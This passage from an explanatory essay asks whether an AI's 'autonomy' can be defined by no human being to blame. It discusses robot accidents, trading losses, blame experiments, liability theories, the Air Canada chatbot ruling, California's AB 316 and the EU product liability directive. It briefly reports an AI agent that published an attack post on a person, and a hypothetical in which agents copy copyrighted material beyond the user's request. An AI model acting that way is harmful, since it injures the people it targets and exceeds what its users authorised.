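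*Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, describes a more ordinary case. Holbrook was a maintenance technician on a line that made trailer hitches. The line had six zones with retractable walls between them. Anyone entering a zone first had to press a button outside its door, which stopped the robots in that zone and raised the walls to keep the neighbouring robots out.

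On 7 July 2015 a robot reached over a lowered wall from zone 150 into zone 140 to collect a hitch, couldn't pick it up, and got stuck across the wall. Holbrook went into zone 150 to deal with it. She should then have left and entered zone 140 through its own door. For unknown reasons, she climbed over the wall instead, so zone 140 still had power and the wall on its far side stayed down.

The lawyers on both sides agreed that this was the most likely course of events. What happened next is less certain, but Holbrook apparently moved the stuck robot out of the way, and the sensors in zone 140 then wrongly registered an empty space for a new part. A shift of only four millimetres could cause this error. A robot from zone 130 brought in another hitch and crushed her head.

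The robot was following its program, which was to deliver a part when the sensors detected a space. The program also made opening a door shut down only one zone. Within hours of Holbrook's death, somebody changed it so that opening any door would shut down all the zones involved. If it had worked that way before, the robot that killed her would have stopped when she first went in.

An easy repair after an accident doesn't prove that anyone should have thought of it before. But the engineering manager of Prodomax, the company that built the line, testified that the walls were there partly to stop people from climbing over them. The wall Holbrook climbed stood only 37 inches above a platform in front of it. The judge ruled that Prodomax had foreseen the misuse and let the product liability claims against it proceed.

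That ruling undermines the claim that nobody could have foreseen the accident, but it doesn't establish that Prodomax was to blame. The judge acknowledged that the line may have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect. Holbrook's employer may also have been at fault. According to Food Manufacturing's *Widower Sues Equipment Manufacturers*, safety inspectors found that the employer wasn't using lockout, a procedure that keeps machinery from restarting while someone is inside, and fined it $7,000. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan noted in 2020 that the employer had stopped paying workers' compensation on the grounds that Holbrook was acting outside the scope of her job, though the employer later settled for $125,000.

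Some of the companies her widower sued had little or nothing to do with the death. A judge dismissed one robot maker from the case in 2019 because none of its machines were involved, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. So a long list of defendants doesn't show that many people contributed to a harm.

An intervention-based definition ranks the line as highly autonomous because it ran without anyone directing it. A definition that requires learning or choosing among different plans would call it automated. The responsibility-based definition would too, if anybody was careless. If nobody was, the unrepaired version would count a fixed program on a factory controller as autonomous. The repaired version probably would not, because the wall layout and sensor sensitivity, rather than how the program made choices, would explain why nobody was to blame.

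### K1 and a bad morning on the market

The people involved in the K1 case disagree about what the machine was supposed to do. Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong investor, let the investment firm Tyndaris manage part of his fortune using K1, a computer system that looked for signs of investors' mood. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Who to Sue When a Robot Loses Your Fortune* calls the resulting lawsuit the first known case over investment losses "triggered by autonomous machines".

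On the morning of 14 February 2018, K1 ordered $1.5 billion of futures contracts that would gain if the S&P 500 share index rose, according to Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune*. The index then fell on news that US inflation had risen faster than expected. This triggered the fund's 1.4% stop-loss, a preset level at which the broker sells to prevent bigger losses, and the sale cost the fund $20.5 million. The index recovered within hours.

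Li sued Tyndaris for about $23 million, alleging that it had exaggerated what K1 could do, and Tyndaris sued him for $3 million in unpaid fees. Li said he had been told that K1 would use deep learning to choose a suitable stop-loss each day. Raffaele Costa, who had sold him the investment, said he had told Li that humans would set it. Daniel Mattes, whose company built K1, said it was never designed to set stop-losses. It only produced signals, and Financial Advisor reports that, in his view, it was up to Tyndaris to decide how to act on them.

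If Costa and Mattes are right, people chose the stop-loss that turned a temporary fall into a permanent loss. They may have chosen it sensibly, since a lower stop-loss can also save a fund from disaster if the market keeps falling that day. If Li is right about what Costa told him, Costa misled him, and someone is to blame for exposing his money to a risk he had not agreed to. Either way, the fact that a machine placed the order does not by itself explain the loss.

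We need to know whether anyone at Tyndaris reviewed K1's signals before the order went out to apply the intervention-based definition, and whether K1 used anything like the "deep-learning capability" that Li says he was promised to apply a learning-based one. So the dispute about the facts affects all three kinds of definition.

Suppose, though, that everybody was honest and careful and Li still lost money. The unrepaired definition would classify K1 as autonomous, but it would also classify a program that buys a sensible mix of shares on the first of every month as autonomous, because markets sometimes crash through no fault of anyone involved. Imagining a person in the program's place fixes this. A human trader who expected the index to rise on 14 February could have lost the same amount just as innocently. K1's loss would count only if K1 had made a mistake that a sensible trader would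 not have made and that nobody could have foreseen.

MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, would pass this part of the test, because a sensible human assistant would not have written the post, and one who did would have deserved blame. The attack therefore meets the definition only if the agent's operator was not morally responsible for it. A complete edit history of the agent's configuration file would help show who wrote the combative lines, but even if the agent wrote them, the operator would not be innocent if he had read them and left them in.

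### Whom people blame in experiments

If people ordinarily use "autonomous" in the responsibility-based sense, they should blame humans less when they think a machine is more autonomous. Experiments can show whether people do this, but not whether they are right to.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 people in total. In the first, 209 people read about an AI that rejected a woman named Taylor for a programming job. Depending on the version, the AI gave no reason, said she lacked experience, or said it rejected her because she was a woman. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI, its developer and the company using it each deserved.

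The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company but had no significant effect on blame for the AI. Together, the explanations accounted for about 17% of the variation in blame for the developer and 8% for the company. In the second study, 406 people read about a hospital's AI that failed to give priority to a woman with symptoms of a heart attack. They blamed the hospital more when she died than when she waited eight hours and received medication. Blame for the AI and its developer also rose, but by less.

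The third study, with 538 people, comes closest to testing the definition. Lima and colleagues told some participants that the hospital's AI had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. They expected this to make the AI seem more autonomous, but it hardly changed how much control people thought the developer had, perhaps because people are hard to persuade that a program is independent of its programmer. The researchers therefore dropped that comparison, and their failure to find an effect on blame doesn't show that perceived autonomy is irrelevant.

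The participants' written explanations are more informative. People who stressed the AI's part in the decision, or said it was to blame, blamed the AI about 1.8 points more than others did and the developer about 0.3 points more. This counts against the idea that ordinary blame simply moves from humans to machines. People who emphasised that humans had programmed the AI blamed it about a point less and the developer half a point more, which fits the definition better.

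Newer experiments found a stronger connection. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people in four studies to imagine two humans, or a human and an AI, processing bank loans together. In the scenario, an audit found that the pair had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not identify which of them was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more responsibility for the human in question.

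In the first study, 302 people imagined being part of the pair. They gave themselves an average of 47.8 points when their partner was an AI and 40.8 when it was a colleague. The effect was small (0.24 standard deviations), and people with an AI partner still gave themselves slightly less than half the points. The difference was larger in the other three studies, between 9 and about 14 points. It appeared whether people judged themselves or somebody else, and for both a filing error and falsified financial information.

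In the second study, 602 people also judged which partner was more autonomous. They saw the human as much more autonomous than the AI, and the larger the gap they saw, the more responsibility they gave the human. In the researchers' statistical model, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 extra points, or about 44%. The fourth study found no similar role for how much of a mind people thought the AI had.

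People who regarded the AI as less autonomous held the human more responsible, which seems to support the definition. But Nyilasy and colleagues measured perceived autonomy without varying it, and they asked about it after people had assigned responsibility. Someone who had just put most of the responsibility on the human might then describe the human as more independent to be consistent. If some people already use "autonomous" to mean that no human is to blame, the two questions also partly measure the same thing, and the circularity objection applies here too.

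The 2026 scale also matters because every point a participant took away from the AI had to go to the human, so no one could answer that the mistake was nobody's fault. Lima and colleagues let people blame everybody or nobody. The 2026 researchers also acknowledge that they used only imaginary bank scenarios, and they did not register their predictions in advance.

In a better test, all participants would read about the same accident, but what the developer could have foreseen would vary. They would then rate separately how autonomous the system was and how much blame each person involved deserved, with the option of blaming no one. If participants rated the system as more autonomous when the accident was harder to foresee, even though the system's code and supervision were the same, they would be using "autonomous" in roughly the sense given by the responsibility-based definition.

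## What does the law do when no human is at fault?

Suppose Tom, the care home resident, needs surgery and a year of physiotherapy after the lifting robot wrenched his shoulders when a lawnmower started outside. If his carers and the robot's makers took all reasonable care, nobody deserves blame for his injury. But Tom will bear the cost unless the law makes someone else pay.

Courts often make people pay for harm that wasn't their fault. The keeper of a tiger has to compensate anyone it mauls, however good the cage was. So even if software is autonomous under the responsibility-based definition, the people it harms can still be compensated.

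Punishment is harder to separate from blame, because crimes usually require a guilty state of mind. The irreducible AI crimes that Abbott and Sarch describe are therefore a bigger problem for the law than Tom's injury. Most proposals for dealing with blameless harm are mainly about who should pay.

### Why the victim usually bears the loss

*Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) starts with a case in which A harms B. B bears the loss if A is a typhoon, but A may have to pay if A is a person. An algorithm fits neither description. Unlike a typhoon, people train it and can switch it off, but B can't sue it.

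*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) explains that the ordinary rules would treat Tom's injury much like typhoon damage. To win a negligence claim, Tom would have to show that somebody caused his injury by taking an unreasonable risk they should have foreseen, and nobody did. Courts impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault, for a few activities such as keeping wild animals, using explosives and transporting petrol. Huberman thinks they shouldn't treat using robots the same way, because those activities are unusually dangerous and a robot may be safer than the person it replaces.

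### Companies that control and benefit from software

Employers already have to pay for harm their employees cause. If a delivery driver runs over a cyclist while reading a text message, his employer has to compensate the cyclist, even if the employer hired and supervised him well. American courts generally require that the employee was doing his job and meant to benefit the employer. Diamantis regards these requirements as rough stand-ins for control and benefit, and argues that companies also control and benefit from their algorithms.

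Under his beneficial-control account, what an algorithm does counts as the company's own act if the company has substantial control over the algorithm and claims substantial benefits from it. Signs of control include designing the algorithm, monitoring it, and being able to modify, override or stop it. Uber had all of these in the Herzberg case.

Neither control nor benefit alone would be enough to make someone liable. If control were enough, a social network would be liable for all misuse by its users, even misuse it made no money from. If benefit were enough, people who search the web would be liable for Google's misconduct, such as copyright infringement, which would be absurd. Diamantis cites estimates that an average user values internet search at $17,500, while Google makes between $10 and $359 from each user, so users get most of the benefit.

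Making a company pay when none of its people did anything wrong may seem unfair, since the money comes from shareholders, employees and creditors. Diamantis replies that these people also gain when the algorithm does well. This is a good answer for shareholders but, as he concedes, a weaker one for employees, because the staff who get the largest bonuses in good years are often the safest from redundancy in bad ones.

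The main objection to the account is that "substantial" is vague. Tom's care home benefits from the lifting robot every day but can't change its code, while the robot's maker can change the code but earned only the sale price. A court might find that both companies meet the two tests, or that neither does. Diamantis accepts that such disputes would be expensive, but thinks they would cost less than the current rule, under which a company is seldom liable for harm caused by its algorithm unless one of its employees was at fault.

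The account is also limited because it settles only whether a company *acted*, and most claims require fault as well. Diamantis would leave fault to a separate test, such as what an average company of the same kind would have known. If the care home and the maker were both as careful as such a company, Tom still gets nothing. The account helps more with cases like the dosing program that three reviewers released, where the company may have been at fault even though none of its staff were.

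In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis goes further. A company that employs an algorithm, meaning that it controls the algorithm and benefits from it, would be liable as if the algorithm were a human employee. If a nurse wrenched a resident's shoulders because a lawnmower had started outside, she would be careless and her employer would have to pay. Presumably a company that employed the robot would also have to pay, even though no human was to blame.

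This requires a court to imagine a person doing the program's job, which is difficult when no person could do that job. The repaired version of the responsibility-based definition has the same problem.

### Agents that own nothing

Huberman would make whoever deploys the machine, whether a person or a company, liable for wrongful harm it causes in the course of its deployment, much as an employer is liable for an employee. Huberman calls such machines "pure legal agents". They could legally act on someone's behalf, but they would not be legal persons.

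*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a comparable arrangement in Roman law. Slaves had no legal personhood, but they could make contracts while managing a fund that their master had given them. The master was fully liable for a deal he had ordered, and otherwise liable up to the value of the fund. The comparison with software is imperfect, because slaves were people whom the law refused to treat as people. But the arrangement shows that a legal system can let one party act and hold another liable for the results.

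Making the deployer pay would compensate Tom, but it might not make the robot safer, because the care home can't rewrite the software. It can only buy a different robot, use this one less, or try to recover the money from the maker.

A more basic difficulty is that, under Huberman's proposal, deployers are liable only for *tortious* harm, the kind for which a person could be sued. A machine has no legal duties, so it is unclear what it would mean for it to breach one. Any proposal that treats software like an employee needs a standard for how badly the software must behave before someone is liable.

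### How many crashes make a fleet negligent?

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes that an AI is negligent if it causes injuries more often than the combined rate for all humans and AIs doing the same activity. The comparison includes AIs because they can outperform people at many tasks, which would make a reasonable-person standard too lenient. It includes humans because there are often too few other AIs for a comparison.

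In an invented example, human drivers have 200 injury crashes in 100 million miles, or 2 per million. A company's driverless fleet has 30 in 20 million miles, or 1.5 per million. The fleet is not negligent because its rate is below the combined rate of 230 crashes in 120 million miles, about 1.92 per million. The next table shows what happens if the same fleet has more crashes.

| Fleet's crashes in 20 million miles | Fleet's rate per million miles | Combined rate per million miles | Negligent? |
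| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 1.50 | 1.92 | No |
| 40 | 2.00 | 2.00 | No |
| 41 | 2.05 | 2.01 | Yes |

The threshold equals the human rate because the combined rate is an average of the two groups' rates, weighted by miles, and so always lies between them. When there is only one fleet, its rate can exceed the combined rate only if it is higher than the human rate. Including AI in the comparison makes a difference only when there are several AIs.

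Suppose a second company's fleet covers 100 million miles with 50 crashes. The combined rate for all three groups falls to 280 crashes in 220 million miles, about 1.27 per million. The first fleet, with its 30 crashes, becomes negligent although nothing about it has changed. Diamantis considers it an advantage that the standard gets stricter as AI improves.

He also thinks the standard would encourage companies to release all the algorithms that make us safer overall, and no others. That isn't quite true in this example. If the first company withdraws its fleet and people drive those 20 million miles, there will be about 40 crashes instead of 30. If the better fleet drives them, there will be about 10. Whether the first fleet makes the roads safer therefore depends on what would replace it, which can't be determined from the combined rate.

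Luck can also determine whether the owner is liable. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average 40 crashes in 20 million miles, but it would have 41 or more about 46% of the time (if crashes are independent and the human rate is exactly 2 per million miles). The owner owes nothing after 40 crashes but is liable for all of them after 41. Larger fleets would make the measurement more accurate, but new products start with small ones.

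The strongest objection to this standard is that it can leave victims without compensation. In the first version of the example, the fleet injures people in 30 crashes and none of them can recover anything. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, the interviewer raised a similar case, in which a self-driving car malfunctions and kills someone but the AI causes fewer accidents than the current baseline. Diamantis agreed that there would be no liability. So the standard gives companies a reason to be safer than average, but it doesn't help Tom if the robot's overall record is good.

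"Negligent" here describes a safety record, not a person's mistake. A company's engineers might do everything we could reasonably ask and its fleet might still have 41 crashes. The company would then be liable even though no human was to blame.

### Separate rules for separate risks

Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, doubt that any single rule can cover all the ways software causes harm, and they propose three rules.

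| What caused the harm | Example | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A program that someone trusted with a task made a wrongful decision | K1's trading losses | The user who delegated the task |
| People and software worked together so closely that nobody can separate their decisions | Journalists using document-sorting software accuse an innocent company | The members of the network, usually starting with the producer |
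| Many programs reacted to one another | A sudden stock market crash | A fund that the industry pays for |

Under the rule for delegated tasks, the user pays for damage if the program had to make its own decisions, it acted wrongfully in a way that no programmer could foresee or explain, and that act breached a legal duty and caused the damage. Applying the rule to K1 assumes that the program itself made the disputed stop-loss decision, which its builder denies.

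Critics say it is unfair to put the whole risk on users. Beckers and Teubner reply that users accepted the risk of delegating a task when they chose to delegate it, and that manufacturers remain liable under product liability law for the risks of building the software. That seems fair to a bank that replaces its analysts with a program, but less fair to a small care home that cannot judge what its robot might do.

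The requirement that no programmer could have foreseen the harm is close to the responsibility-based definition, and it shows how awkward that definition would be as a legal test. To get money from the care home, Tom's lawyer would have to defend the programmers by arguing that none of them could have foreseen his injury, while the home would argue that one of them should have.

The example of the journalists is based on the Panama Papers, a real investigation into tax avoidance, but Beckers and Teubner invented the mistake. The software sorts the documents as intended and the journalists check its work carefully, but the published story still makes a false accusation. A court would treat the accusation as an act of the people and software together. The victim could sue the news organisation or the software's producer, and whichever was sued could then recover a share from each of the others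 according to how much control and benefit each had. Beckers and Teubner use control and benefit to divide the damages, while Diamantis uses them to decide whether a company acted at all.

The stock market example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when a trader's fake orders set off a rapid fall in American share prices. Beckers and Teubner think similarly programmed trading algorithms caused most of the damage by reinforcing one another. They suggest a fund, financed by a small fee for access to the market, that would pay only when the algorithms had together broken a rule. Without that condition, anyone who lost money on a bad day could claim. The regulator could also order firms to slow their programs down.

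With three rules, people will argue about which one applies. The rule for close cooperation covers only cases that the delegation rule doesn't, and the fund covers only cases that neither rule covers. A victim might have to lose two arguments before they can claim from the fund.

### Tracing the harm back to people

Mukherjee and Chang instead look harder for human fault. They worry that an AI's autonomy becomes "a shield" for the people behind it. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches several other AIs, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The AIs can't be sued, and the user's request was too general to count as an instruction to copy anything.

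Their proposal, operational agency, uses features of the AI as evidence about people. How the AI pursues goals stands in for intent, what it predicts stands in for foresight, and its safety design stands in for care. A court would then draw a graph of how the developers, deployers, users and AIs affected one another, and use it to divide the fault. In the CreatorBot case, it might matter whether the developers had rewarded the AI for collecting as much as possible, and whether they had given it any way to recognise material it shouldn't copy.

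This could expose a company that is laundering its agency by blaming an algorithm. But a program's predictions are an unreliable guide to what its makers could foresee. Even if investigators discover that the lifting robot's neural network had detected the lawnmower and predicted that Tom would resist, that doesn't show that any engineer could have known the robot would react by pulling harder. The method can help a court tell hidden fault from real innocence. But if everybody really was careful, even a perfect graph won't identify anyone at fault, and Tom will still need somebody to compensate him.

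### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts and legislatures have begun to deal with the argument that software is responsible for itself. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of getting their ticket, but it linked to a page that said the fares could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied, and the airline refused.

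Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". People often say that the airline itself claimed its chatbot was a legal person, which goes a little too far. Rivers called the suggestion "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

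Moffatt won because Rivers found Air Canada at fault for not taking reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Rivers didn't have to decide whether the airline would have been liable if it had tested the chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot had still made an error nobody could have predicted.

### California's ban on a defence

A California law, AB 316, deals with the same argument more directly. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, described it in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) as a simple guardrail that would help ensure accountability.

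Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. If Tom lived in California and sued the robot's maker for negligence, the maker could not defend itself by saying that the robot acted autonomously. But it could argue that no careful engineer would have foreseen what the robot did, and if the court agreed, Tom would probably lose.

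AB 316 stops defendants from using a machine's autonomy as a reason to excuse people, the circular argument that the responsibility-based definition seems to invite. They have to talk about control and foresight instead. The statute doesn't define "autonomously", although its definition of AI, which Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* reproduces, includes systems with varying levels of autonomy. A defendant who used "autonomously" in the responsibility-based sense couldn't argue that the software had caused a harm for which no human was responsible, but he could present most of the evidence for that conclusion.

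### Defective software in the European Union

The European Union has gone further towards liability without fault. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and makes clear that software is a product. A manufacturer must compensate people for injuries that a defective product causes, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires, and courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after its release.

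The new rules cover products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must write the rules into national law by 9 December. The original text said "after 9 December", but the EU corrected the date in May 2026. The old law covers only products put on the market before 9 December, so the mistake would have left products released on that day under neither law.

Under the directive, Tom has to show only that the robot was defective and that the defect injured him, not that an engineer was careless. If the complexity of the technology makes this excessively difficult, he can succeed by showing that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely, unless the maker rebuts this. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.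 So even if Sparrow is right that a warning moves moral responsibility from a weapon's makers to its buyers, a similar warning in a care robot's manual would not move this kind of liability.

But the maker also doesn't have to pay if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Izquierdo Grau, in *Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, calls this defence one of the pillars of product liability law. It depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what this particular maker knew or could afford to find out, so a careful engineer may be blameless for missing a fault that her company must still pay for.

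It is unclear how this defence fits with another part of the preamble, which says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Tom could argue that the robot's defect was its ability to learn dangerous movements, which its makers knew about from the start. The makers could argue that the defect was its particular reaction to the lawnmower, which nobody could have discovered. If a court accepted Tom's description, makers of learning machines would rarely be able to use the defence. Member states may also remove the defence for certain kinds of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

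The directive also leaves out many harms that software causes. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover property that people use only for work, or data that they use for work even some of the time. Purely financial losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't count by themselves. Li could not have used the directive to recover the money K1 lost, and a woman whom a hiring program rejected because of her sex could not use it to claim compensation for the discrimination.

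The proposed AI Liability Directive, a companion law covering claims based on fault, would have helped with some of these cases. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that their fault had caused the damage. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports, and formally withdrew it that October. The withdrawal makes little difference to blameless harm, because making fault easier to prove doesn't help when nobody is at fault. It matters more to people like Li, who say that somebody misled them and have to prove it under national law.

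### Who gains from the word "autonomous"?

If "autonomous" means that a program can cause harm for which no human is to blame, companies have a reason to call their software autonomous wherever liability depends on blame. Diamantis thinks the current rules already reward companies for replacing people with software, because a company is liable for its employees' mistakes but often not for those of its algorithms. In *Employed Algorithms*, he writes that some companies have noticed this and are automating quickly to limit their liability.

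Suppose a company's staff cost £1 million a year and cause £300,000 of harm, which the company has to pay for. Software would cost £1.2 million and cause the same harm, but the victims would bear it. The company saves £100,000 by switching to software, even though the total cost rises from £1.3 million to £1.5 million. If the company had to pay for the harm either way, it would keep its staff.

The responsibility-based definition doesn't excuse a careless company, but a jury may not notice that. A company could also try to make its software meet the definition, by splitting decisions up until nobody is at fault or by not looking for problems it would then have to fix. Deliberate ignorance is blameworthy but hard to prove.

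The obvious remedy is to base liability on something other than blame, such as whether the product was defective, or whether the company controlled the software and benefited from it. A company that proved its software was autonomous would then still have to pay for the harm, even though nobody was to blame. The definition is still useful to lawmakers because it helps them see whether negligence law is enough. If every harm a program could cause would be somebody's fault, ordinary negligence law can in principle compensate the victims. Otherwise, some victims will not be compensated unless there is also a rule that doesn't require fault.

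But it would be a mistake to write the definition into such a rule. If companies had to pay without fault only when their software was autonomous, they would have a reason to avoid the label. The cheapest way might be to hire somebody to approve the software's decisions and act as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when they go wrong.
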